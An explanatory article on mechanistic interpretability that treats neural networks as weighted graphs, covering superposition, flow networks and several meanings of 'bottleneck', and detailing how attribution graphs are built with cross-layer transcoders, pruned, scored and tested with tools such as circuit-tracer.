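# Neural Networks as Weighted Graphs: Attribution Graphs, Circuit Tracing and Bottlenecks

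## Networks as weighted graphs, and what a bottleneck is

A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Researchers who want to follow these steps often draw them as a weighted graph. Nodes stand for parts of the network, or for things the network represents. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it affects, and a number on each arrow gives the size of the effect. The practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a trained network produces its behaviour. Researchers can usually read every number inside the network they study, but a large model has billions of them, so a graph is useful only if it leaves most of them out.

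Researchers disagree about what to leave out of the graph. They choose different nodes, put different quantities on the arrows, and reach different conclusions about whether a computation runs through a few narrow places or spreads over many parallel routes. They disagree partly about the networks themselves and partly about what words mean, especially "bottleneck".

### What a transformer computes

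Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities.

For each token, the network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer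 perceptron) block. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 96 such layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into logits.

Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors from that position and each earlier one, and converts the match scores into weights that sum to one. It uses those weights to average the value vectors from the same positions, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add together.

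An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a list of numbers, typically four times as long, whose entries are the neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron (the original transformer used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the length of the stream.

Every block adds to the residual stream, so the vector after any layer is the sum of the embedding and everything the attention heads and MLP blocks have written so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this view central because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions. Because blocks only add to the stream, layer 30 can still read what layer 3 wrote, unless a block in between has cancelled it by writing its negative. Elhage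 and colleagues calculate the strength of such a long-range connection by multiplying the earlier block's write matrix by the later block's read matrix, and they call the product a virtual weight. A graph of a transformer therefore has many edges that skip layers, and each is a possible route around the blocks in between.

### From neurons to features

Most neurons in language models make poor nodes because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron would make a good node if, for example, it had a high value on the word "blue" and a value near zero everywhere else, and raising it by hand made the model's output drift towards blue things. Early work on vision networks found neurons of roughly this sort, but they seem to be rare in language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that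 attention heads have the same problem, so using larger built-in parts does not solve it.

The leading explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at Anthropic and Harvard trained small networks on synthetic data in which they controlled how often each input property occurred. One network had to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties occurred often, it represented the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When properties occurred rarely, such networks could store more of them than they had dimensions by using directions that were not at right angles. This caused interference, because the directions partly overlapped and one property could produce a false signal for another.

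A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is rare. When only a few features are present on any one input, most of the possible collisions between them never happen. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features in total. Each neuron is one coordinate axis of the activation space, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training need not align feature directions with these axes, so a single neuron can respond to several features.

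Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If feature directions are orthogonal but rotated away from the neuron axes, a single neuron can still respond to several features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives this counterexample and adds that polysemantic units appear even in models with spare capacity. Polysemantic neurons make poor graph nodes whether or not superposition is the cause.

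The usual replacement is the feature, a learned direction or unit in the model's activity that tends to stand for one recognisable thing. Researchers find features by training a second, sparse network on the activity of the first. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and report that on the order of a hundred are active at each token position. A readable graph is possible only because so few features are active at once.

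Features are the product of a method that could have produced different ones, so a node labelled "refusal" is best read as a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests without necessarily being the only place where the model represents refusal. Some features also have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

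### What an arrow's number can mean

A directed graph consists of nodes and edges, with each edge pointing from one node to another. A path is a chain of edges followed in the direction they point. A transformer's graph for a single prediction has no loops, because information moves only to later layers and later positions. Researchers call part of the graph a circuit when they think it carries out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish two traditions of studying circuits. In one, researchers look for a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that reproduces a capability across a dataset. In the other, they trace how features interact on a single prompt.

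The number on an edge represents different things in different papers, which is easy to miss in drawings of the graphs. In the oldest usage, it is a fixed parameter. *CoNNect* (2025), a paper on shrinking networks, treats neurons as nodes and trained weights as the numbers on the edges between them. Such a graph is the same for every input. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one input x, one hidden neuron and one output. Leaving out the nonlinear step, the formula is y = 1 + 5(2 + 3x). The edge from the input to the hidden neuron has weight 3, and the edge from the hidden neuron to the output has weight 5, whatever the value of x.

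The number on an edge can also be the source's effect on its target for one particular input. With x = 1, the hidden neuron has the value 5 and contributes 25 to the output. With x = 0, it has the value 2 and contributes 10, and with x = −1, it contributes −5. Ameisen and colleagues define the edges of their attribution graphs this way, multiplying the source node's activity on the prompt by the weight that connects it to the target, so different prompts give different graphs.

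An edge with a large fixed weight can have little influence on a model's predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer and computed the virtual weights between its tokens, features and logits. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the logits favoured the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. By their measure of influence on the model's predictions, that weight was about three orders of magnitude below the most effective weights from the same token.

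Finally, the number can be a limit, the most that an edge may carry, like the capacity of a pipe or road. A trained network does not come with such limits, so anyone who wants one has to derive it from something else, such as an attention weight. Unlike parameters and effects, limits cannot be negative. Effects also don't divide up a fixed supply. A feature can add 25 to one node and 40 to another in the same step, whereas water that goes down one pipe is no longer available to the next.

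### Flow and cuts on an example graph

Flow network theory describes the limits on how much a graph can carry. A flow network has a source s, a sink t, and a capacity on every edge. A flow assigns an amount to each edge. No edge can carry more than its capacity, and at every node other than s and t, the amount coming in must equal the amount going out. The value of the flow is the total amount sent from s to t.

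Take a graph with three nodes, a, b and c, between s and t, and with six edges. Call it the example graph.

| Edge | Capacity | Amount carried in one maximum flow |
|---|---|---|
| s→a | 4 | 3 |
| s→b | 3 | 2 |
| a→c | 2 | 2 |
| b→c | 3 | 2 |
| a→t | 1 | 1 |
| c→t | 4 | 4 |

Three routes lead from s to t, namely s→a→t, s→a→c→t and s→b→c→t. A large graph has too many routes to list, but matrix multiplication can count them. The adjacency matrix has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Its square gives the number of two-step routes between any pair of nodes, and its cube gives the number of three-step routes. For s and t in the example graph, the square gives 1 and the cube gives 2. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) explains this method and applies it to neural networks.

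To find the maximum flow, push as much as possible along one path, then along another, until no path has room left. Sending 2 units along s→a→c→t fills a→c. Sending 2 along s→b→c→t fills c→t. Sending 1 along s→a→t fills a→t, and the total is 5. (The general procedure, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson devised in the 1950s, can also take back flow that an earlier step sent the wrong way. Here that is not necessary.)

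The capacities of the graph's edge cuts rule out any larger flow. An edge cut divides the nodes into a group containing s and a group containing t, and its capacity is the sum of the capacities of the edges that cross from the first group to the second. Each of a, b and c can be in either group, so the example graph has eight cuts. The cut with the smallest capacity separates t from all the other nodes. The edges a→t and c→t cross it, so its capacity is 1 + 4 = 5. The next smallest cuts have capacity 6.

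The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the largest possible flow always equals the capacity of the cut with the smallest capacity. *Network flows*, a set of lecture notes (Cafiero, 2025), explains that no flow can exceed any cut's capacity because whatever travels from s to t has to cross every cut. The other half of the proof starts from a flow that cannot be increased and considers the group of nodes that s can still reach. A path to these nodes can follow edges with spare capacity, or go backwards along edges that carry flow, since that flow could be withdrawn. In the example graph, the group is s, a, b and c. Every edge leaving the group must be full and no edge entering it can carry flow, because otherwise s could reach more nodes. The edges leaving the group are therefore a cut whose capacity equals the flow already found.

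*Visual Analytics of Cascaded Bottlenecks in Planar Flow Networks* (Post, Gillmann and colleagues, 2018) warns that a full edge need not be a bottleneck. The bottleneck of a flow network is in general a set of edges. In the flow above, a→c is full, but increasing its capacity doesn't increase the maximum flow, because the limit lies further on. Increasing the capacity of c→t from 4 to 5 raises the maximum flow to 6, but increasing it further has no effect, because other cuts have capacity 6.

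A cut can also be made of nodes. A node cut is a set of nodes, excluding s and t, whose removal leaves no path from s to t. If a single node is enough, it is a bottleneck node. The example graph has none, because removing a leaves the path s→b→c→t, and removing b or c leaves s→a→t. Removing a together with either b or c separates s from t. The mathematician Karl Menger proved in 1927 that when no edge joins s directly to t, the number of nodes in the smallest node cut equals the greatest number of paths from s to t that share no nodes between their ends. The example graph has two such paths, s→a→t and s→b→c→t, so the theorem also implies that a node cut needs at least two nodes.

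### Four meanings of "bottleneck"

In graph theory, a bottleneck is a small cut, and this definition is sensitive to edges with small weights. Deleting a→t, the weakest edge in the example graph, lowers the maximum flow only from 5 to 4, but every remaining path then crosses c, which becomes a bottleneck node in a graph that previously had none.

Interpretability researchers often use "bottleneck" in a different sense, for a vector with few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues apply the term "bottleneck activations" to the residual stream. They calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 times as many neurons before the stream as it has dimensions, and the same number after it. All communication between these neurons has to pass through the stream. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that early layers of language models pass certain information to later layers through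 small subspaces of the stream, one of which, in GPT-2, has only three dimensions.

The size of a cut is easy to confuse with the number of dimensions, because changing what counts as a node can turn one into the other. If we draw the residual stream after some layer, at all token positions together, as a single node, that node is a bottleneck in any transformer, because every later computation depends on it. This follows from the architecture and does not show that capacity is scarce, since the stream has thousands of dimensions at each position. If we instead draw the features inside the stream as separate nodes, the same cut contains hundreds of nodes.

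A third usage comes from ablation experiments, in which researchers switch off part of a model and call that part a bottleneck if the behaviour collapses. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the vocabulary, they identified a direction in the residual stream that on average disposes the model to say that word at some later point. They call the space of sparse combinations of these directions the J-space. The intact model was nearly always right on questions that need an unstated intermediate step. When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on these questions fell to near zero, but performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly suffered. Calling the removed part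 a bottleneck therefore makes sense only if the task is specified, since it was indispensable for one kind of task but almost irrelevant to another.

A collapse after removing a part also doesn't show that every path crosses that part. Removing c from the example graph cuts the maximum flow from 5 to 1. An experimenter who saw this drop might well call c the bottleneck, although the path s→a→t avoids it.

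In neuroscience, "bottleneck" usually refers to a store that holds few items at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, use it in this sense for the human mind, whose working memory most estimates put at three or four slots, and they compare it with the J-space. The comparison depends on how one counts. Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 J-space directions active at a typical position, well above the human estimate. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six words were detectable at any moment across all the layers they examined, and one or two within a single layer. Dehaene and Naccache think the figure of 25 is probably inflated, since several directions can be facets of one idea.

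The J-space has more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, and in the layers where it is most active, those directions spread across most of the stream. It is therefore not narrow in the sense of having few dimensions. A store can hold very few things at a time even if it can draw them from a very large range of possible contents. The J-space is also not a cut for the model as a whole, because much ordinary text prediction continues without it.

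Researchers have built on this vocabulary in four ways. Feature graphs, the best known of which are attribution graphs, use learned features as nodes and trace how they affect one another on a single prompt. Component graphs use the network's built-in attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and include an edge only if interfering with it changes the network's behaviour. Flow networks give every edge a capacity, which is used to calculate how much can flow from input to output. A method called attention flow, for example, uses attention weights as capacities. Finally, some researchers argue that no single graph is right, because the same network can be represented by several graphs with different nodes, paths and bottlenecks.

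## How an attribution graph of features is built and pruned

Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced the current way of building attribution graphs, argue for using features as nodes. People can often work out what a feature means by reading the texts on which it is active, whereas a graph of attention heads and MLP blocks doesn't show what each one is doing on a given prompt. Once researchers fix a few quantities, they can also calculate the effect of one feature on a later one by multiplication, so every edge has an exact value. Nor do they have to guess the mechanism beforehand. They can use the graph to form a hypothesis, for example that one feature activates another, which makes a certain word more likely. They can then test it by changing the features' values inside the original model.

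The sparse network that supplies the features also replaces parts of the original model. Both the exactness of the edges and the gaps in the graphs result from how this replacement works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

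### Cross-layer transcoders

Two features can have a linear connection only if nothing nonlinear lies between them, and an MLP block is nonlinear. A sparse autoencoder, the older tool for finding features, does not remove this obstacle, because it learns to rebuild a vector from a short list of that vector's own features. It describes what the model represents before and after the block, but not how the block computes one from the other. A transcoder learns to predict the block's output from its input, so its features can replace the block.

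Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda traced circuits this way in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), using a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

Take layer 3 as an example. Let x₃ be the residual stream at one token position as the layer's MLP block receives it, and let y₃ be the block's true output. The encoder computes the activations f₃ of the layer's features:

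f₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

Each row of the matrix E₃ is one feature's encoder vector, the direction in the stream to which the feature responds. Multiplying the row by x₃ gives the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU passes this number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The decoder then adds up what the features of the first three layers write to layer 3:

ŷ₃ = D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

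Here ŷ₃ is the transcoder's estimate of y₃, and the matrix D₁₃ holds the vectors that layer-1 features write to layer 3. Training lowers the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss adds up the squared errors of all layers:

L(reconstruction) = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖²

The sparsity loss adds up a penalty for every feature in every layer:

L(sparsity) = λ Σ tanh(c · ‖D‖ · f)

In this formula, f is the feature's activation, ‖D‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty approximates a count of the active features. Without the factor ‖D‖, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

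Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small research model with 18 layers. The largest one for the small model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. A Haiku transcoder with 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token, has an error of 21.7%. By this measure, its features miss more than a fifth of the output of Haiku's MLP blocks.

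Letting each feature write to many layers shortens the paths in the graph. Models often strengthen the same information in several successive layers, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder represented all of them with features in layer 1, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may skip steps that the original model takes. Cross-layer transcoders also have far more parameters, because each feature needs a decoder vector for every layer it writes to. For Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million features would take roughly 210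 hours on one H100 GPU.

### The local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with all its MLP blocks swapped for the transcoder's reconstructions. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on prompts where the small research model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement model chose the same token as the original on half of these prompts. Small errors in early layers change what later layers receive, and they compound.

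For a graph of one particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record its internal values. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP block's true output and the transcoder's estimate. They also freeze the attention patterns, the weights with which each head averages information from different positions, at the values the original model used. Finally, they freeze the normalisation denominators. (Before a block reads the residual stream, a transformer divides the vector by a measure of its size, which is another nonlinear step.)

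After these corrections, every activation and every logit matches the original exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point but departs from it elsewhere. When they perturbed both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph includes the information that a head moved but not why the head attended to that position.

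### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node. Each token of the prompt has an embedding node. Each feature active at some position has a feature node there, so the same feature can appear several times. An error node stands for the correction that the researchers added at one layer and position. Output nodes stand for the most likely next tokens. The usual software, *circuit-tracer*, includes the smallest set of tokens that covers 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

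Edges start at embedding, feature or error nodes and end at feature or output nodes. The weight of an edge is

A(s→t) = activation of s × virtual weight from s to t

Embedding and error nodes have no separate activation, so the vector itself replaces the first factor in this product. The virtual weight measures how strongly the vectors that s writes line up with the encoder vector of t after passing through every linear route between the two nodes. Some routes run straight along the residual stream, and others pass through attention heads, which act as fixed matrices once their patterns are frozen. A cross-layer feature writes at several layers, and its edge adds up the effects of all these writes. The edge excludes effects that go through a third feature, because the graph shows them as paths of two or more steps.

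A feature's input equals the sum of its incoming edges because every nonlinear step except the feature's own threshold is frozen. The vector that reaches the feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The feature's input is the dot product of this vector with the feature's encoder vector, which equals the sum of the dot products for the individual contributions. Each of these products is the weight of one edge.

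The example graph from the previous section becomes a tiny attribution graph if we read its numbers as effects instead of capacities. Here s is an embedding, a, b and c are features, and t is an output. Feature c receives 2 from a and 3 from b, so its pre-activation is 5. If that exceeds the threshold, its activation is also 5, and the edge of 4 from c to t implies a virtual weight of 0.8. Feature a receives 4 and has outgoing edges of 2 and 1, which imply virtual weights of 0.5 and 0.25.

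Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* why this arrangement was an advance. Earlier researchers measured a feature's importance either by switching it off and rerunning the model, which takes one run per feature, or by using gradients, which gives a faster but less accurate estimate. In the local replacement model, a single backward pass from a target gives the exact effect of every earlier node on it. These effects are exact for the replacement model, but the original model may work differently.

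Edges can also be negative. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football". The graph leaves out inactive features, however, so a feature that matters because other features kept it inactive does not appear unless the researcher adds it by hand.

### Influence over all paths

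Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which parts matter, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence, its share of the effect on the output over all paths. They count all paths because a node can affect the output without having an edge to it. In the example graph, feature b has no edge to t, but it supplies most of the input to c, which supplies most of the input to t.

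Pruning starts by replacing every edge weight with its absolute value, then dividing the weights entering each node by their total so that they sum to 1.

| Node | Incoming edges | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 from s | 1 from s |
| b | 3 from s | 1 from s |
| c | 2 from a, 3 from b | 0.4 from a, 0.6 from b |
| t | 1 from a, 4 from c | 0.2 from a, 0.8 from c |

Let A be the matrix that holds these normalised weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it. Just as powers of the adjacency matrix count routes, powers of A add up their strengths, so the total over paths of every length is

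B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. To see why the two sides are equal, multiply I + A + A² + A³ + … by I − A. Every term except I cancels, so the series including I is the inverse of I − A. The series always comes to an end here, because the graph has no loops. In the example, the longest path has three steps and A⁴ is zero.

The influence of c on t is 0.80, the weight of its only edge to t. Feature a has a direct edge of weight 0.20 and a path through c that contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so its influence is 0.52. Feature b has only the path through c, so its influence is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The three values add up to 1.80 because a path through two features counts fully toward the influence of both. When a graph has several output nodes, each node's influence is its average influence on them, weighted by the probabilities of their tokens.

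Taking absolute values means that suppressing an output counts as much as promoting it. If the edge from a to t were −1, the influence of a would still be 0.52, even though its two paths would have opposite effects on t. Influence therefore ranks nodes by how much they are involved, and a researcher has to check the signed edges to see whether they promote or suppress an output. The ranking has some support from an experiment in which Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature on 20 prompts. Influence predicted the change in the original model's output better than direct edges or activations did.

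### Pruning

The pruning algorithm removes nodes first, then edges. It ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones as long as their combined influence stays within 80% of the total. It then renormalises the remaining edges and recalculates influence in the smaller graph. Each edge's score is its normalised weight multiplied by the influence of the node it enters, or by the token's probability if that node is an output node. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until they make up 98% of the total score.

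Suppose we rank only the three features of the example graph. Feature c has 0.80 of the total 1.80, or 44%. Adding feature a brings the share to 73%. Adding feature b would bring it to 100%, which is over the limit, so we prune b. Four edges remain, and the second step keeps all of them, since even the weakest, from a to t, has 7% of the total score. Every path from s to t now passes through feature a, so pruning has created a bottleneck node.

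In real graphs, the default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues chose the two thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. A higher node threshold can keep several times as many nodes. For long prompts, computing the full graph first takes too much computation, so the software can instead explore only the nodes that look most influential so far. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen limited their graphs to 7,500 features because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

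Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda simplified their graphs differently in 2024. Their algorithm extended paths one step at a time and kept only a fixed number with the highest attribution at each length. This search can miss a feature that acts through many paths, each too weak to be kept. The influence matrix adds these paths together before anything is removed.

Sparser transcoders also give smaller graphs, so researchers can shrink a graph by training for sparsity or by pruning harder. Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind compared the two methods in a joint replication introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They got the best results by using transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the rest.

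### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at embeddings, when every path is traced back to its origin. The rest starts at error nodes, because only embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from features and embeddings, with more influential nodes given more weight.

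The two scores differ if b in the example graph becomes an error node, which means deleting the edge from s to b. The influence that starts at s is now 0.52 and the influence that starts at b is 0.48, so the replacement score is 0.52. To calculate the completeness score, note that a and t get all their input from ordinary nodes, while c gets 40%. Weighting a by 0.52, c by 0.80 and t by 1 gives (0.52 + 0.32 + 1) / 2.32, or 0.79. Completeness is more lenient because every well-explained step raises the score, even if tracing further back leads to an error node.

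For a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer ones. The replacement scores were much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37 respectively. Path length can explain a gap like this, because if a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, 64% of the influence can be traced back through two steps but only 41% through four.

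When researchers score a pruned graph, they count the pruned nodes as errors. With the default settings, pruning usually lowers completeness by about 20%. Neither score measures how well the graph matches the original model's mechanism. A graph with no error nodes would score 1 on both, even if the transcoder had learned a different way of producing the same activations.

### The acronym graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with a prompt about a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The small research model correctly continues with "DAG". The graph explains why the model chose this one token.

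The pruned graph still contained too many features to discuss one by one, and several played the same role. Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different capitalisations and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for this prompt, and all three features had positive edges to the same later features. The researchers group such nodes by hand into supernodes. An edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the edges between their members, with more weight given to target features that draw most of their input from outside their own group.

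The simplified graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place in the acronym, such as a group that promotes tokens with an A in second position. These first-letter features promote a "say DAG" group, which promotes the output. Each group also has a direct edge to the output that passes only through attention heads. Features for being inside an acronym, and for an N at the start of one, also have positive edges to the output. The word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph cannot show.

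They then tested the graph in the original model. They set every feature in one supernode at a time to the negative of its original activation and measured the effect on the other supernodes and on the probability of "DAG". Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened a supernode that promotes "DA", as the graph implies.

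Some results were weaker than the diagram suggests. Suppressing the group for an A in second position at this strength had only a minor effect on the output. The A group contains one feature, while the D group contains six, and most of the A group's effect passes through the "DA" group. Suppressing the A group five times as strongly changed the output. Researchers also have to choose which layers to apply a suppression in, because a cross-layer feature writes to many of them. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the output, and they held attention patterns fixed throughout.

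These choices make some confirmations nearly automatic. If the graph has an edge from one feature to another, overwriting what the first one writes will almost certainly change the second, because the edge is calculated from the same fixed weights. Effects two or more steps away are the informative part of the test. The acronym experiment passes it for the main paths, since suppressing a word changed the output as well as the next features on the path. This is good evidence of the rough order of the steps, but little evidence of the exact size of any edge.

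### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph records a single run of a model. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors call such graphs "execution traces" and point out that a graph can show how a model adds two particular numbers without showing how it adds numbers in general.

Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that do not depend on the prompt. Part of each edge comes from one feature writing to the residual stream and a later feature reading from it at the same position, with no attention head between them. The weight of this connection, which is the same for every input, is the product of the later feature's encoder vector and the sum of the vectors that the earlier feature writes to the layers between them. Together, these global weights would form a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model.

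Most of the diagram is hard to read because of interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active on the same text. Many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games led to unrelated features. In a wider sample covering about 150 million tokens, a significant share of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together, though some of those pairs may be active together on texts outside the sample. Turner, Wu and Batson's one-layer transformer has the same problem on a small scale.

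One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × E[f(s) f(t)] / E[f(t)]

Here V is the global weight, f(s) and f(t) are the activations of the source and target, and E is the average over many tokens. After this adjustment, far more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But the adjustment can also turn a tiny weight into one of the strongest because the two features often occur together. It also handles suppression badly, since a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time. Restricting the diagram to one kind of prompt worked better, and with arithmetic prompts most of the connections were readable.

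### Open tools and supported models

Anthropic has not released its transcoders for Claude, so outside researchers work with open models. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes and prunes graphs and lets users test them by changing feature values. Anthropic credits the library to two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, offers the same functions without programming. The research group EleutherAI released a separate library, and the company Goodfire built its own version for internal use.

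At the end of 2025, Hanna and colleagues listed models of up to 14 billion parameters. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists transcoders for these families:

| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | cross-layer |
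| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | per-layer |

Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat one of the best-known results from Claude, Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses features for Texas to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Gemma 2 2B's graph for this prompt also contains Texas features. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of these features by −4 and set features for California, found with a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The intermediate step therefore exists in at least two unrelated models, although redirecting it took an unnaturally strong intervention.

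Training new transcoders has also become easier. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Storage was a large part of the problem because training uses the model's recorded activity on 300 million tokens. Compression reduced this data from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 across GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are higher than the scores for the patent prompt, but they come from different models and texts.

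Other researchers have applied the method beyond text-only models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders and the same edge formula to study how a version of Gemma 3 combines images with text. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to FLUX.1, an image-generation model. At the same sparsity, its transcoders were about as accurate as otherwise identical sparse autoencoders, or slightly more accurate, in all six places where the two were compared. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) adds a tool for studying how editing a fact stored in Gemma 2 2B changes the model's graph.

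One extension adds attention features to the graph to deal with the frozen attention patterns. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), Neuronpedia can now draw graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that contain both attention and transcoder features, which the research group OpenMOSS developed. For each attention feature, the interface lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another.

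### Automatic labels and groups

Grouping and labelling features remained the slowest step. Ameisen and colleagues tried to form supernodes automatically by clustering features that write similar vectors or have similar edges, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues still described annotation as highly manual. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposed a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

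*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) automates the whole sequence. It starts from an attribution graph and gives each node two lists of numbers for every prompt. One list shows how much each input token contributes to the node's activation, and the other shows how much the node contributes to each candidate output. Two nodes count as similar only if they have similar numbers in both lists, which keeps nodes that promote a word apart from nodes that suppress it. An algorithm then groups similar nodes. For each group, a language model writes several possible descriptions, and another model predicts the numbers from each description alone. The system keeps the descriptions that give the most accurate predictions.

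Arora and colleagues first tried the descriptions on eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the system's descriptions with an expert's, scoring both by the correlation between predicted and actual numbers. The system scored about the same as the expert on the effects of input tokens (0.77 against 0.78) and higher on effects on the output (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the system, because it chose the best of 20 attempts using the same kind of score.

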